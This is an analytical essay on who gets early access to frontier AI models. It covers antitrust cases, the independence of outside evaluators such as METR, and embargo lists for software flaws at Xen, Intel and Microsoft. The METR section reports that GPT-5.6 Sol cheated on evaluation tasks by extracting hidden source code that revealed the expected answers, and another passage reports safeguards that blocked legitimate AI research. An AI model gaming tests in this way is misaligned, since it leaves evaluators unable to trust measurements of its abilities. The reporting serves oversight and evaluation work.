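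| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |

The case resembles *Trinko* if nobody outside OpenAI can buy the model before April, because Cursor is then asking for something that OpenAI doesn't yet sell. If every other coding tool can buy it in January and only Cursor has to wait, the case is closer to *Aspen Skiing*, as was Windsurf's exclusion from the Claude 4 launch.

Windsurf would still have found it hard to win a case. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell the capacity it took from Windsurf to other customers, so it may have given up no profit. OpenAI would have had another defence against Cursor, because a well-founded fear that a customer will break its contract is an ordinary business reason not to supply that customer.

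Courts look for a sacrifice of profit as a sign that a company wanted to exclude a rival. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) criticises this test as inconsistent with the law's own standard, which is about exclusion. For example, if OpenAI withholds a new model from Cursor and enough Cursor users move to Codex to get it, OpenAI profits immediately and sacrifices nothing, but Cursor is just as excluded as if OpenAI had lost money.

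American lawyers disagree about how far *Trinko* limits claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) cites *Viamedia*, a 2020 appeal in which the court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended such claims and treated *Aspen Skiing* as still the leading case. Michael Kades, speaking as an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, also considered *Trinko* much narrower than many companies and their lawyers suggest.

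Even so, courts often reject claims by customers who lose access. A federal appeals court applied *Trinko* against a company that had lost access to a rival's heart-rate data, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims*. JD Supra's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* describes a case closer to model access. The judge accepted that a cloud company's decision to end a customer's interconnection services could be a refusal to deal under *Aspen Skiing*, but she dismissed the claim, partly because the customer hadn't adequately alleged a specific intent to monopolise.

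Proving market power is probably the biggest obstacle to a claim against an AI developer. American courts rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than half the market, and no developer received half of the spending on model APIs in 2025. Anthropic had the largest share, well ahead of OpenAI at 27 per cent and Google at 21 per cent.

A start-up might instead argue that a frontier model is an essential facility. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, it would have to prove that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't duplicate it, that the monopolist denies access, and that the monopolist could feasibly provide access. As long as several developers sell comparable models, the claim fails on the first element because none of them is a monopolist. It would also fail if three developers each refused for their own reasons, although the start-up would then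 be much worse off. Agreeing among themselves to refuse would break the law, but section 2 doesn't prevent them from deciding separately.

### EU law: Bronner and Android Auto

The EU forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Its courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent, and a company with about 40 per cent can be dominant if other evidence supports it. A claim against Anthropic would therefore have a better chance of getting past this first stage there than in the United States.

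*Bronner* (1998) set a demanding test for refusals. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery network, which belonged to Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable to that company's business. The small publisher could still sell through shops, kiosks and the post, so its case didn't meet the test.

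The court relaxed this test for some platforms in February 2025. Google's Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused a request from Enel X, an Italian company, to make Android Auto work with Enel X's app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million, and Google challenged the decision. The court held that access needn't be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform so that other companies could use it too. A refusal can then be an abuse if it harms competition and access would have made the app more attractive to consumers.

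Under *Bronner*, Cursor would almost certainly lose a case against OpenAI, because it could run on Claude, Gemini or Grok. Under the Android Auto judgment, assuming OpenAI was dominant, Cursor would only need to show that the new model made its product more attractive and that the delay could harm competition.

The test would depend on what counts as the platform. Cursor could argue that the platform is OpenAI's API, which OpenAI built for outside companies and has sold to them for years. OpenAI could reply that each model is a separate product, and that it built this one for Codex and hasn't yet opened it to anybody. OpenAI has a good case that *Bronner* applies until it lets another outside company use the new model, after which Cursor's argument seems stronger.

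The Android Auto judgment also allows some delay. A dominant company may refuse access if it is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise the company must make access possible within a reasonable time, and it can ask for appropriate payment. Three months might be reasonable if a developer needs to test new safeguards or find chips, but less so if the same model is already running without problems in its own coding tool. OpenAI's fear of copying doesn't fit the security exception well, because copied outputs don't endanger the API itself. A court might still accept it as a separate justification.

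Both legal systems are far too slow for a dispute about a head start. Enel X approached Google in 2018 and waited more than six years for the court's ruling. Anthropic took 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and at that pace a developer would release more than 25 models in six years. A judgment can bring compensation and discourage further refusals, but it comes too late to give a company access to a model while it is still new.

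### British principles and a gap in EU switching rules

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described what it wanted from this market before either dispute. Its April 2024 update on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products, set out six principles:

- Access: companies can get the inputs they need without undue restrictions.
- Diversity: the market keeps a range of business models, both open and closed.
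- Choice: businesses and consumers have enough options and can switch between them.
- Fair dealing: companies don't behave anti-competitively, for example by favouring their own products.
- Transparency: users have the right information about the models' risks and limits.
- Accountability: those who develop and deploy models answer for their outputs.

Giving a new model to Codex months before Cursor would be hard to reconcile with the principle of fair dealing, and perhaps the principle of access. The CMA could raise a concern without first deciding whether a model is indispensable. But the principles are guidance, so a company can't sue over them. To impose binding rules of conduct in advance, the CMA must first designate a company as having strategic market status, which requires substantial and entrenched market power. That is hard to show where the leading model changes every few weeks.

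Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a short lead can do lasting harm, because a company that leads for a few months may win customers and keep them. They propose a duty of neutrality between a developer's customers, including its own products.

The EU's Data Act gives some protection to cloud customers who want to change providers. Since September 2025, they have been able to leave on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers won't be able to charge for the move. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that nobody has yet ruled on whether a model API counts as a cloud service under the Act.

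Even if it does, the Data Act's switching rules cover customers who choose to leave a supplier, but not those the supplier cuts off. Anthropic could give Windsurf less than a week's notice, and OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days only because their contract provided for it. A European programmer who pays for Cursor has even less protection, because OpenAI and Cursor negotiated that notice period between themselves.

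## Testers, researchers and reviewers who depend on the developer

When OpenAI withheld a model from Cursor, Cursor could still offer its users Claude or Grok. Organisations that test models for danger have no such substitute, because only a model's developer can supply it before release. They therefore need the cooperation of companies they may have to criticise. The best-known outside tester is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, does related work, as do the government bodies UK AISI and CAISI.

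### How METR tested GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. Testers need such a version because a refusal caused by a safeguard doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

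| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So OpenAI supplied both the model and part of the evidence for METR's reassuring conclusion.

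OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

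METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR had more editorial freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had a right to approve the report, but each could redact its own private information or withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings.

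| METR's work, by publication date in 2026 | What METR examined | What the company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four developers | Redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model without safeguards, and its raw reasoning | Approve or block the post |
| Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten days, and Anthropic's own data | Edit the summary, subject to METR's agreement |
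| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |

Anthropic didn't use its veto in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports no redactions and only minor changes after the company's comments.

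Government testers are in a stronger position. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose directive led Anthropic to switch off its best models in June 2026. A developer would hesitate to refuse it. AISI cannot make a comparable threat. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview while Germany's BSI could only ask questions, so a government's access may depend on what the developer thinks of that government's testers.

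Neither institute needs the developers' money. METR doesn't accept it. It is funded mainly by donations, including some from AISI, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. If METR fell out with a developer, it could lose early access and have to buy computing it now gets for free.

### Should evaluators keep their access private?

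Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* started a debate on LessWrong in mid-2026 about what access outside groups could get and what they could say about it. One participant asked whether METR and others could use Claude Fable 5 without the safeguards that blocked some AI research and security work.

A METR employee replied that METR had said nothing publicly about its access to models, except those whose evaluations it had already published. The employee added that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure AI research skills. The employee thought that if a developer refused METR access, METR could complain publicly at some point, usually in its evaluation report, but didn't remember the exact policy.

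Another participant suggested two reasons why an evaluator might neither confirm nor deny having special access. Hackers and spies might target the evaluator to steal its access keys. Other organisations might also pester the developer for the same treatment. Outsiders currently rely on developers' goodwill, so giving them access should be as easy and free of risk for developers as possible.

Critics replied that a developer loses almost nothing by ignoring such requests, and that evaluators shouldn't be making the companies' arguments for them. One said it would be "clearly very bad" if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the issue. Apollo's position proved easy to state when someone asked. A participant answered that Apollo did not have Fable without the strict limits on AI research. METR had already disclosed its railfree access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

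The security argument has some basis. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit, and that in May others had probed its systems. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. But attackers can already guess that METR has valuable access, since it is known for testing unreleased models. Confirming that it also had a less restricted version of Fable would probably add little to the danger.

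Secrecy makes more sense before a developer has announced a model. METR (2026) limits information about such models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. Once a model is on sale, secrecy mostly harms other evaluators and the public, so the critics had the better argument about Fable. A group that a developer turns down can't tell whether others got more access, and readers don't know whether a reassuring result came from testing the full model or a restricted one.

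The case for sparing developers extra requests also shows that developers can influence people without having to ask. Its supporters were willing to keep quiet to protect the goodwill that access depends on, and no company is known to have asked them to. Another participant, whose team was negotiating for computing capacity, wondered whether choosing a European data centre over an American one would hurt the team's chances of access, and how the team could be seen as trustworthy.

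Nardo doubted that outsiders could do much to prepare, because the criteria for early access kept changing. Before Mythos, good security seemed likely to matter most. Then Anthropic chose organisations with critical software for Glasswing, so a safety research group with perfect security still wouldn't have qualified. Soon afterwards, the US government made nationality the obstacle.

### Studying a model and using it

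Participants in the debate also distinguished between access to study a model and access to use it. Someone studying a model may need to train it further, look at its internal workings, or write the start of an answer and see how the model continues. Someone using a model for their own research mainly wants the version the developer's staff use, with high usage limits and few refusals.

An evaluator can have access to a model for testing without being able to use it to speed up its own research. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, which was enough to run some tests but too short to speed up a research project lasting months. As far as Nardo knew, METR and AISI handled unreleased models but couldn't use the best internal ones to accelerate their work. Nardo thought that giving outside groups the same models as the developers' staff might help them more than multiplying their headcount by ten,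 because a fixed lag puts them further behind as AI progress speeds up.

Around 2023, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the GPT-4 base model, the version before it was trained to follow instructions. One participant recalled that a message on Slack was enough to get it, though this favoured researchers who already knew somebody to message. Most people didn't want the base model because it was much less useful for ordinary work. Developers were less willing to share "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but haven't been trained to refuse requests.

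Nardo expected safeguards to cause few problems for outside researchers, but several participants disagreed. One, at Forethought, said Fable blocked strategy research fairly often in about five days of use. Another couldn't use it for work on training even toy models, and gave up partly because they feared it might secretly do worse work on the prompts it accepted. A third used about two million tokens on experiments with small models without any trouble. These are only anecdotes, and filters meant for biology may have caused some of the refusals. But security workers could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for fewer restrictions, while nobody in the discussion knew of a similar scheme for AI research.

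### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Signatories must also consider the risk of theft and protect the model accordingly. The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for an evaluator and can't find one.

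Under these terms, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails looks like ordinary good practice rather than a favour. But the code doesn't entitle any particular group to a model. A developer could give METR the less restricted version, refuse it to Apollo, and argue that its evaluators had adequate access. The code also doesn't help a safety researcher who wants to use Fable for programming or data analysis.

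### METR inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious assessment so far looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment.

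METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4 times. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

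Readers can't settle that question because much of the other evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

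Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could make the race more dangerous. They are also trade secrets, so Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to redact them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration could last. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urges Congress to subpoena the full version.

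METR had considered the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report much less important. In its March review of that report, METR (2026) found five and thought that publishing them would have added little to the public's understanding. It did object to how Anthropic had labelled some of them, such as a passage described as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

### METR criticised Anthropic all the same

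Along with the November assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"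 would have told readers more, a criticism it could not have made without seeing the private report.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about employees' use of the model. Three months later, Anthropic let METR examine far more internal data than before. In this case, at least, an evaluator kept its access after publicly criticizing the developer.

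METR's dependence still affected its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the option to withdraw silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Cutting weak claims can be justified, but comparisons would help readers who want to know which developer is safest.

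In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end METR's access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

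These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its findings still have value. Its criticism of Anthropic's August report is strong evidence that it can reach and publish conclusions the company would rather avoid. The headline estimate is weaker evidence of independence, because rapid progress appeals to investors as well as worrying people who fear losing control of AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the LessWrong debate, one participant had suggested that developers might use METR's estimates to advertise their progress without releasing their best models.

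Three weeks before the November assessment came out, Anthropic promised METR better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team has six people. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the publication rules. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

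The November assessment didn't yet follow these rules, since Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it. How broadly Anthropic interprets the categories will determine how much more readers learn from later assessments. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can still end METR's access or turn to other evaluators.

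Another evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also sells services built on frontier models and is one of OpenAI's chosen cyber partners, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR accepts free tokens but refuses company money, which makes it more independent than Accenture in this respect.

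### Early models for writers and investors

Writers, investors and online commentators also get models early, usually to try them out and talk about them. In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that recipients seem to feel they are expected to praise the models in return. This is one person's impression, but that person works at a company that gives out early access.

A commentator with early access can publish on launch day, when interest is highest and everyone else is still trying the model for the first time. This creates an incentive to avoid harsh reviews, since one could mean no invitation next time, and the commentator may never find out why. The developer can create this incentive without punishing anyone, by continuing to invite people who like its products.

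Investors have another reason to be positive, because good publicity can raise the value of their shares. Reid Hoffman wrote his book with GPT-4 while he was on OpenAI's board, so early access was only one of his reasons to think well of the model.

There appears to be no systematic evidence that early access makes reviews of AI models more favourable. Simply comparing early reviewers with later customers wouldn't show whether it does, because developers may choose people who were already enthusiastic, and may give them an unfinished version or more help. A better study would follow the same reviewers over many releases and compare their opinions of models they received early with their opinions of models they had to wait for, using other people's ratings to adjust for differences in quality.

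Readers can't answer the question from the testimonials in launch announcements either, because the developer selects them. Suppose 40 people try a model early and only ten love it. If the developer quotes five of those ten, every quotation will be glowing, and may be sincere, even though the other 30 testers were unimpressed or had mixed feelings.

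## Advance notice of software flaws: an older early-access list with public rules

Long before frontier models existed, software makers had to choose who would learn of a security flaw before the public did. The usual method is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, the maker writes a patch, and selected companies get the details under an embargo, a promise of secrecy until an agreed date. Those companies can protect their customers by the day of publication, when competitors without early access can only start work.

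Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that giving more organisations advance notice of a flaw is fairer and protects more people, but makes a leak more likely. He worked at the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has helped with tens of thousands of such cases.

### One embargo at the Xen Project

Xen is free software that lets one physical computer run many virtual machines, which hosting companies rent to different customers. A flaw in Xen can let one customer read another's data. The project has had a written security policy since December 2011. By April 2012 the policy included a predisclosure list of organisations that get advance notice of flaws. Only large hosting companies and makers of widely deployed software qualified then.

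An embargo that spring showed how much the policy had left undecided. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) gives a day-by-day account on behalf of Xen's security team. On 9 April, the discoverer told the team about a flaw involving an instruction on Intel processors. On 17 April, the team sent list members a patch and set publication for 1 May, giving them 14 days to prepare.

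On 28 April, one member asked for more time. The team refused because its rules didn't provide for an extension. The member then canvassed the others and exaggerated how many supported it. Chief executives of several companies got involved, and the member put intense pressure on the employers of some of the security team, without success. About 13 hours before the scheduled publication, the member approached the discoverer's employer, and the discoverer asked for a delay. The policy gave the discoverer control of the date, so the team gave in with less than four hours left.

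By 3 May, people outside the list had heard that something was wrong and were writing to ask about it. For several days the embargo had no end date. Xen published on 12 June, by which time list members had known about the flaw for 56 days. In Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, a member of the security team blamed large corporations with slow update processes for leaving most users exposed. Some list members had been ready on time and were annoyed at having to hold back their fixes.

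The delay did have one benefit. In mid-May, the team realised that its patch was incomplete, and it later sent out a simpler one. If Xen had published on 1 May, users would have installed the incomplete patch while attackers studied the flaw.

### Who should be on the list?

During the embargo, a hosting company asked for advance notice, but the team thought it was too small to qualify. Its larger competitors might have been patching their servers in the meantime. Jan Beulich, a developer at the software company SUSE, replied to Jackson that members should use the embargo only to prepare updates, because installing them early gave some companies an unfair advantage. Wilson, an engineer at Amazon, wanted the process to eliminate the days of risk for everyone who used Xen, directly or indirectly.

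Excluding all hosting companies and telling only software makers was one way to avoid favouring some hosts over others. But in the Xen Project's 2012 discussion, Thomas Goirand pointed out that he belonged to both groups, since he worked on Xen software and had a small hosting company. George Dunlap of Citrix, quoted in Beulich (2012), thought early notice might also put those who didn't receive it at greater risk between the private notice and the public one.

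Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update* proposed widening the list by dropping the size requirements for hosting companies, vendors and distributors. Xen's committers, the developers who vote on such changes, approved this unanimously, and it took effect in May 2013. Since 2015, applicants have had to post their applications to a public mailing list.

Under the Xen Project's *Security policy*, applicants must link to public web pages that show what service or software they offer, how they use Xen and how the public can report flaws to them. The team posts its decision on the same mailing list. It can't accept incomplete applications, and rejected applicants can appeal. Even a volunteer project with two or three developers who each work three or four hours a week is very likely to get in.

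Xen publishes the names of all 70-plus members, from Amazon and Oracle to OnePoundWebHosting. They normally get two working weeks' notice. Until the embargo ends, they may tell their customers only that a problem exists, its reference number and the planned publication date. They can usually patch their own servers in the meantime, but only with the team's permission.

### What the public rules achieved

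A second embargo, in 2014, tested the wider list. Amazon warned customers that it would restart some of their virtual machines by a certain date, and the press noticed that Xen was about to publish a flaw. Xen Project's *XSA-108* explains that the flaw was fairly minor, but nobody who knew that was allowed to say so. Hosting companies rushed to apply for the list. The policy's change history records 27 additions between 26 September and 1 October, the day the flaw was published. One was SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, which joined two days before publication, but most were much smaller.

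Public rules therefore let companies with no special relationship to Xen join the list while the information was still useful. But the team had to check these applicants in a hurry. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) describes staff searching applicants' websites for evidence that they used Xen. Staff mostly waived the requirement for a public security policy statement because nobody could say exactly what it meant. An attacker posing as a small hosting company would have had the best chance of getting onto the list that week.

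Members had also understood the rules differently. Some patched their public servers during the embargo, while others thought this was forbidden and resented it. In 2015 Xen clarified that members could normally do so (Xen Project, 2015). Large members probably still gain more from the same two weeks, since they have more engineers to test a patch. But Xen can remove them from the list, as it did Intel in 2015 after a membership review.

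Publishing the rules didn't prevent leaks. In November 2012, Xen extended another embargo, but one member failed to stop the announcement it had already scheduled. Xen Project's *Uncontrolled disclosure of advisories XSA-26 to XSA-32* (2012) reports that seven advisories became public early as a result. The security team had warned of this danger in April, when it first refused to extend an embargo.

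Xen also took until January 2026 to close the gap that the lobbying member had exploited. The security team now decides on any late change to an embargo date, so there is less reason to pressure the person who discovered the flaw.

Some organisations with a serious interest in security still don't qualify. A company that runs Xen only for its own use needs at least 300,000 virtual machines, which rules out nearly every hospital and bank. In 2021, Xen turned down ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, because its rules had no category for organisations that monitor flaws and alert others. In Xen Project's *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list* (2021), the team explained that it had no discretion to waive the requirements and suggested that some of the organisations ANSSI served might qualify in their own right.

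The refusal was defensible because a national agency couldn't pass the information on during an embargo, so those it protects would still be unprepared on publication day. It was also consistent, because the team had no power to make an exception for a government. A frontier developer that depends on a government's goodwill would find it much harder to refuse.

### Meltdown and Spectre: Intel decides whom to tell

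Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in more than a decade's worth of processors. They let a program read memory that should have been off limits, including passwords and encryption keys. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. Google normally allows 90 days for repairs. It extended the deadline twice, eventually to 9 January 2018, but the news got out on 3 January.

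Intel had no public list or application process. In its letter to a House of Representatives committee, Intel (2018) said it had told only companies that could help develop, test or install repairs, including computer makers and cloud providers. These included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but news of the flaws leaked first.

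Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it was nearly certain that Beijing had known of Intel's discussions with Chinese companies. Alibaba said any suggestion that it had shared information with the authorities was speculative and baseless. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

Intel argued that telling power companies or hospitals wouldn't have produced repairs any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This argument is reasonable for organisations that could only wait for a patch, but weaker for the government's emergency team, whose job was to advise everyone else. Caught by surprise, the team first linked to advice that only replacing the processor would fully fix the problem, and later told people to install patches. Manion judged the process reasonably successful overall, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing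 a leak. His own organisation usually told more people and had seen only a few leaks in 30 years.

Manion also acknowledged that telling governments is a problem because they are customers and regulators, but some might use a flaw to attack others, so a company has to decide which ones to trust. Google left that decision to the chipmakers, according to Global News' *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked*. Senator John Thune said that only IBM, among the companies senators questioned, reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

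Smaller cloud companies had the clearest complaint. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could announce almost at once that their cloud customers were largely protected. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, said others had had "a six-month head start" while his staff were scrambling. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Several excluded companies set up a Slack channel to share information, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*.

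The small host prgmr.com, which had been on Xen's list since 2014, was among the companies that later joined the channel. Its place on that list didn't help, although the flaws affected every version of Xen. Xen's fair rules covered only the embargoes that Xen controlled, and according to Xen Project's *Information leak via side effects of speculative execution* (2018), the discloser had set the timetable and process for these flaws.

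### Leaks from Microsoft's partner programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives makers of security software details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its patches, so that their products can block attacks on computers that haven't been patched yet. Microsoft's public *MAPP Criteria* describes the criteria for joining as "objective, measurable", and any security company that meets them may apply. But Microsoft makes the final decision at its sole discretion.

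In 2012, Microsoft removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that DPTech had disclosed information that exposed a major Windows flaw. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. The programme had 81 participants at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Weighs Fixes to Code-Sharing Plan After Suspected Leak* (2021).

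In the summer of 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. Experts in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) saw signs of a leak in the timing of the attacks and in how several groups attacked at once. Microsoft said there were several theories but didn't disclose what it had found.

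In July 2025, Microsoft limited what it sends to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A 2021 Chinese law gives companies 48 hours to report a flaw. Under the current rules on Microsoft's website, these members get general information six hours before the patches are released, but they don't get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Other members can progress to 24 hours' or five days' notice, and Microsoft invites a few into a higher tier.

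The restriction is easy to justify given the programme's history, but it also applies to Chinese companies that have never leaked anything, and it leaves less time to protect their customers. Xen has no such restriction. Its list includes Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, and its application requirements don't mention duties to report flaws to a government. Published criteria can only exclude risks that someone foresaw, while Microsoft's discretion let it respond within weeks of the SharePoint attacks.

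### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Advance notice and early model access both give selected organisations a head start in defence, but they differ in ways that affect how well public rules would work.

| | Advance notice from Xen | Early access to a restricted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has a claim | Hosting companies, vendors and distributors of any size that use Xen, and organisations that run it on a very large scale for themselves | Almost anyone with software to protect |
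| When the head start ends | Usually after two working weeks | When the developer widens access or a rival catches up |
| Cost of adding a recipient | An email, and some risk of a leak | Computing capacity, and some risk of misuse |
| What the recipient can do | Repair a known flaw | Find new flaws, write software, do research |
| After a breach of the rules | The recipient still knows the secret | The developer can cut off access |

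Xen's rules may cause little resentment partly because the wait is short. A host left off the list gets the same patch two weeks later. Project Glasswing's members had Mythos for six months before Anthropic opened applications for direct access. The Meltdown embargo also lasted about six months, and its exclusions did the most damage to competitors. A fair list therefore matters more for models than for most software flaws, but it is also harder to run.

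Computing capacity is one reason. Xen could admit 27 organisations in six days because sending the same email to more people takes no extra computing capacity. A developer short of chips can't promise a model to everyone who passes a test. It has to rank applicants or limit how much each may use, and ranking brings back some of the discretion that public rules were meant to remove. Capacity isn't always the obstacle, however. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic denied that a lack of capacity was keeping more organisations from using Mythos.

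A bigger difficulty is that a model has many uses. Xen's security team mostly has to check that an applicant supplies or runs Xen, which a public web page can show. No comparable fact settles whether a bank or a water company should get a model first. Advance notice of a flaw also has few uses besides defence or attack, so Xen loses nothing by sending it to companies that compete with one another. But an AI developer may be giving a model to a company that will use it to build a rival product.

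A developer that hosts its model can admit an applicant with no reputation more safely than Xen can, because it can watch for misuse and stop it. Information about a flaw can't be taken back once it is shared, as Microsoft found with Hangzhou DPTech. The ability to cut off access also gives the developer more power over those it admits, since a company that builds its defences around a model has more to lose from being cut off than a hosting company has from missing a few of Xen's advance notices.

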